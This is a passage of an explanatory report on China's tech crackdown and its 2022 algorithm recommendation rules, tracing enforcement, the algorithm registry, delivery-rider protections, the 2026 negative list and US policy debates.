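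Zhang calls this the HAPPY model: a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that has to "yelp" to be heard. Enforcement swings from very lax to very harsh as a result, a pattern she traces to the party's years of guerrilla warfare and not to Xi alone. The CAC's treatment of Didi fits the model well, since the agency acted first and wrote the rule a week later. The model is less useful for explaining why the leaders chose tutoring over some other source of public anger. It is also compatible with every motive above, so it can't be used to tell which mattered most. I think picking one would oversimplify the four cases.

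### Competition with the United States

Angela Zhang argued that the campaign gave the Chinese government more leverage to push companies toward advanced technology, and that the new reviews made domestic stock exchanges more attractive than foreign ones. The scale of the Chinese technology firms' losses had suggested instead that their American competitors would benefit.

Early evidence on the crackdown's effects was mixed. The New York Times wrote that it was dampening entrepreneurship, and Nikkei Asia warned that closer regulation could discourage Chinese companies from expanding abroad. Protocol, however, mapped how Chinese technology companies had expanded in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America during 2021. DemTech, which cited the map in February 2022, linked the expansion to pressure at home and new restrictions in the United States. To the extent that this is right,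 the crackdown increased the competition American companies faced from Chinese companies in those markets.

The number of new venture capital and private equity funds in China fell 42 percent in 2024, to the lowest level in a decade, according to Caixin's *A New Gold Rush Begins in China's Hard Tech Sector* (2025). But Caixin attributes part of the fall to American restrictions on investing in China, so the figure can't be used to measure the crackdown's effect.

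Policy had turned by then. In February 2025 Xi met a group of private entrepreneurs that included Jack Ma, and a week later Alibaba announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. That July the STAR Market opened a special tier for 32 technology companies that had yet to make a profit. Caixin's *China’s Accelerated IPO Clearances Highlight Focus on Tech* (2026) reports that in 2026 the securities regulator cleared the robot maker Unitree to list 73 days after accepting its application, beating the market's previous record of 88 days, set by the chip designer Moore Threads. The regulator's chairman, Wu Qing, said technology companies now make up more than 30 percent of the value of mainland China's stock market, according to the state-run Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

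None of this suggests that the crackdown disabled China's technology sector. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the main constraint on Chinese AI in 2026 is a shortage of computing power, which companies are trying to work around with different hardware and open models. American export controls on chips are a much more direct cause of that shortage than anything SAMR or the CAC did in 2021.

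It is harder to say whether the crackdown helped China. The technology analyst Dan Wang argued in 2021 that American trade restrictions had set off the country's drive for self-sufficiency from 2018, two years before regulators stopped Ant's offering. So Chinese chip and robot makers might have received the same support even if Beijing had left Alibaba and Didi alone. Lasting harm is more likely among the consumer internet companies, because they lost foreign investors and, in Didi's case, about 18 months of new customers.

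## China's rules on recommendation algorithms and what followed

On August 27, 2021, a week after the government passed the Personal Information Protection Law, the CAC published draft rules for recommendation algorithms. The privacy law had already touched on automated pricing. The draft also covered video recommendations, search rankings and the time couriers get to deliver meals. In *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first* (2021), Barrett reported that Kyle Freeman, a partner at the law firm Dezan Shira, called the draft the first of its kind in the world.

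The CAC took public comments for a month and approved a final text on November 16. On December 31 it issued the rules jointly with SAMR and the ministries responsible for police and telecommunications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). The rules took effect on March 1, 2022. No archived copy of Protocol China's coverage of them has been found.

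### What the provisions require

The algorithm provisions apply to internet services in mainland China. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of the final text, lists five kinds of software, which generate or synthesize content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. The table compares its main duties with those in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

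| Article | Duty | Change from the draft | Fine under the provisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 11 | Promote approved values, especially on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows | Fines for breaching the front-page duty disappeared | No |
| 17 | Offer a way to switch off recommendations, and let users choose or delete their profile tags | Users lost the option to revise tags, but a missing off switch became a finable offense | Yes |
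| 20 | Protect workers when software assigns their jobs | The final text mentions pay and rest | No |
| 21 | Avoid unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits | Minor rewording | No |
| 24 | File certain algorithms in the algorithm registry within 10 working days of launch | Companies got 10 working days to report changes instead of five | Yes |

Where the last column says no, regulators have to rely on other laws.

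The censorship that Li An described at ByteDance removes posts, while Articles 6 and 11 affect which of the remaining posts people see. They require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official terms for content the party likes, so companies must favor such content in their feeds. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate rankings or hot searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision, which bars them from using their feeds for political purposes of their own.

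Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, considered the rules the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how platforms prioritize content, which matters more now that there is too much to read. But he told Schoenmakers (2021), in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*, that officials could already intervene fairly easily, often by telephone. The rules mainly gave them a clear legal process.

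Article 17 lets companies choose between offering a version of the service that does not target a user's personal characteristics and offering a convenient way to turn recommendations off. User tags are labels that software attaches to a person, such as "considerable buying power", which it might infer from a phone model or a shopping list.

Platforms can use similar inferences for the pricing that Article 21 prohibits. They estimate what each customer is willing to pay, and loyal customers or owners of expensive phones can end up paying more than newcomers for the same product. Chinese users call this "using big data to kill the mature", in Creemers's translation.

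The CAC weakened the draft in some ways. It dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" and removed users' explicit right to demand an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm seriously affected them, although companies must still explain themselves and accept liability. The final text added protection for elderly users, a ban on generating fake news and a ban on using algorithms for anticompetitive purposes. The last ban probably reflects SAMR's involvement.

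### Doubts about enforcement

In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used Douyin to test whether the draft could work. She pointed out that Douyin's algorithm exists to keep people watching, while Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction. Editing tags would not give users much control, because the app learns at least as much from which videos they watch, and for how long, as from any explicit label. TikTok already let people download their data, which came as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows.

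That left turning off recommendations as the only realistic option, and Toner doubted many people would do so, because the recommendations are most of what makes the app enjoyable. She still thought other countries would probably adopt whichever parts of China's approach worked.

Creemers was more concerned about the penalties. Since 1996, ministries had been unable to impose fines above 30,000 yuan ($4,600) for breaches of their own rules, a sum he called pocket change for Alibaba. He suggested that the CAC might get around the limit by counting every affected customer as a separate violation. He also expected the limit to rise, and the final text raised the maximum fine to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). Regulators can impose it only if a company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are grave.

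The fine understates the pressure on companies, though. Only weeks before the draft appeared, the CAC had ordered app stores to remove Didi, so any large platform could see that displeasing the agency might cost it far more than 100,000 yuan.

### Meituan rewrites its delivery times

Meituan had reason to change its algorithm before the provisions existed. Meituan and its rival Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of Chinese food delivery, and their software assigned orders and set deadlines for the riders. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Workers Trapped in the System", an investigation based on dozens of interviews. Sheehan and Du (2022) write in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that riders were speeding and running red lights to avoid heavy fines for lateness. Some routes the apps recommended went against traffic or through walls.

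Meituan responded the next day by giving riders eight minutes of "flexible time". Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, and critics complained that it was making its users solve the problem.

In July 2021, SAMR, the CAC and five other government bodies told delivery platforms to stop setting deadlines with the "strictest algorithm" and use a "moderate algorithm", which weighs several factors and allows more time. The worker protection article appeared in the CAC's draft a month later. Meanwhile, police detained riders who tried to organize strikes. Sheehan and Du see this as a familiar pattern in which the government punishes independent organizing while addressing the complaint behind it.

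Meituan then had to file its dispatch algorithm in the registry. According to its public entry, the software calculates four possible delivery times and shows the longest on the order page. An employee at one of the two companies told Sheehan and Du that adjusting these algorithms had become a top engineering priority, which is good evidence that the pressure reached the engineers. The filing is weaker evidence about riders' working conditions, because even the longest of the four times may leave them little time to deliver.

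### What the registry and the off switch revealed

The CAC published the first 30 registry entries in August 2022. Kendra Schaefer, then at the consultancy Trivium China, said in Fortune's *China’s big tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms* (2022) that she knew of no other country with such a public list. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) raised the possibility that companies had compromised closely guarded secrets.

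The public entries contained no such secrets. Most were a single page of short answers. Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list gives this formula:

hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

The entry does not explain how Weibo measures any of these. An outsider could have guessed as much, according to *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022).

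More detail comes from the registry's user manual, which includes screenshots of the forms companies fill in. Companies must name every dataset they used to train the model and where it came from. They must also declare whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment that the public never sees. Other forms cover "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention, but the manual does not show their contents. Companies apparently do not have to hand over code.

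It is uncertain how much of this the regulators could use. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry could help the CAC identify gaps in its knowledge and give it a basis for further demands. Article 16 had required companies to publish the basic principles of their algorithms since March 2022. In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator was still ordering platforms to do so, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

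Companies quickly added the off switch. Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all had one by the middle of March 2022, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). Xiong Jie, an IT professional, tried the switches at the time and reported that even someone who knew what to look for needed a fair amount of time to find them. His article is available in translation from CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*.

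Xiong then turned off recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The main page showed at most three new items a day. Old answers kept reappearing, sometimes twice on the same page, and nothing came from the site's own list of popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was deliberately making the page unpleasant without recommendations. This was one person's rough count on one app, and no larger test is known. But it shows a gap in Article 17, which requires an off switch but sets no standard for what users see after using it.

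The CAC began another campaign against the same problems in November 2024. Semafor's *China cracks down on big tech’s use of algorithms* describes it as closely echoing the 2022 rules. Six months later, the agency reported some results but said that problems persisted, including the poor quality of recommended content, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* reports that Douyin introduced a tool that shows users what they recently browsed and lets them adjust their preferences. This is closer to the control Toner found missing in 2021, because it starts from what people watched and not just from tags.

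### From video feeds to generative AI

The registry has had more influence than most of the requirements introduced with it. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the government reused it in the next regulation, which covered "deep synthesis", the use of AI to make synthetic media such as deepfakes. Providers had to watermark AI-generated content, respect people's rights to their own likeness and avoid harming the "nation's image". The two regulations created and amended the registry, which Sheehan says became a cornerstone of China's AI governance.

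The government's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended the filing system for news feeds and delivery apps to chatbots. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. The extension required little legal invention because the provisions had included "generative or synthetic" algorithms in their definition since the first draft, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

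The labeling rules developed in a similar way. Article 9 of the algorithm provisions already required platforms to label any unlabeled AI-generated material before letting it spread further. Platforms can do this only if they recognize the material, so the labeling measures that took effect on September 1, 2025, begin with the companies that generate it. These companies must add one label that people can see or hear and another in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. Someone who wants to deceive people can still remove the metadata, so the system probably works less well on determined forgers than on ordinary users.

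### The 2026 negative list

In January 2026 the CAC returned to delivery times and prices, issuing a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms must avoid in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing. On February 3 it called in many companies and told them to apply the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026).

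TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports that by May, 14 major platforms had introduced 63 changes and made 139 commitments. Several promised not to assign orders according to a worker's age, gender or past record of accepting jobs. Platforms also promised not to charge people different prices based on their browsing history or purchasing power. The travel site Qunar set up a task force on price discrimination against repeat customers. Article 21 had already prohibited unreasonable price differences of this kind for four years, so these promises suggest it had achieved little.

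The CAC admitted that some platforms corrected problems selectively or would not act until their competitors did, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Platforms have an obvious commercial reason not to act first. If Meituan alone gives its riders more time, its customers wait longer and may order from someone else. A rule that binds every platform removes that risk, which is a better argument for regulating delivery times than any in the companies' filings.

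The changes for riders became more concrete over the year. In late July, an app in parts of Suzhou began extending riders' deadlines by the time they spend at red lights. Meituan and two competitors promised to try this in parts of Beijing. Meituan has also held 11 rounds of disclosures about how it assigns orders, sets prices and decides penalties, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

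On October 8 the labor ministry proposed rules on gig work, in 54 articles, that would require platforms to explain their algorithms to workers and have a person review any decision to ban an account or stop sending it jobs, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026). By November 10, 18 companies had signed agreements on labor rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. Meituan and Taobao's instant-delivery service abolished fines for lateness, according to *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026) from the Chinese youth news site 中国青年网.

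In Renwu's article six years earlier, riders ran red lights to avoid those fines. Most of the evidence for the improvement comes from state media, officials and the companies. Figures on accidents and hourly earnings before and after the changes would be more convincing, but none of these reports provides them.

### The rules in American arguments

Americans compared their tech regulation with China's from the day the draft appeared. Bloomberg's *China plans control of tech algorithms US can only dream of* (2021) described Beijing claiming authority over services that the US government had struggled to regulate. In April 2023, Reuters reported, in an article Sheehan cites, that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was pushing for AI regulation after China had acted. That year, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese developers already faced heavy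 regulation, so American rules would not put China ahead.

Events since then mostly support the view that regulation alone does not make a country lose the AI race. China added the labeling measures in 2025 and the negative list in 2026, and its AI industry kept advancing, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. This does not show that similar rules would work in the United States. The CAC can summon companies and extract promises without first winning a court case, and it still reported selective compliance.

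Opponents of regulation draw the opposite lesson from the rivalry. Senator Ted Cruz argued at a hearing in May 2025 that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by imposing European-style rules on its developers. The best Chinese evidence for his side is a prediction by the law professor Angela Zhang, who warned in Yicai Global's *China's Tech Regulators Strike Again* (2021) that the new rules could weaken ByteDance's main advantage, its ability to predict what people want to watch. The off switch for recommendations is hard to find and unpleasant to use, so it was never likely to have that effect.

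A heavier burden on ByteDance would not have helped American companies much either. The provisions apply only in mainland China, where Facebook and YouTube are blocked, and do not cover TikTok's service abroad. American firms would gain only if the rules also weakened the products that Chinese companies sell elsewhere. The requirements for generative AI could more plausibly do this, because a model trained to give approved answers may give the same answers to users abroad.

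Others object to treating the rules as a model at all. Sara Bundtzen of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, discussed the options for democracies in *What China’s Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* (2022). Bundtzen wrote that China was "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance" to tighten its control over online discourse. Articles 6 and 11 support the concern, as does the CAC's campaign against pessimistic posts in September 2025. In the United States, the First Amendment would rule out an order to promote the government's values.

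The objection applies much less to the 2026 measures, which concern fares, deadlines and penalties. Creemers noted in 2021 that the European Union's consumer protection plans were fairly close to China's because both responded to the same problem. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, dispute the idea that China's AI governance is monolithic and driven by the state alone. The delivery rules fit their argument, since journalists and sociologists drew attention to the problem before regulators acted. An American legislature could copy the ban on personalized price discrimination without the provisions on "positive energy".

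The registry would be harder to adopt elsewhere. Sheehan and Du compare it with model cards, the short documents in which AI developers describe a model's intended use and performance. Model cards often report how well a system works for different groups, so outsiders can look for bias. With China's registry, the public can read a brief summary, but the security assessment goes to the government, which decides what counts as a risk.
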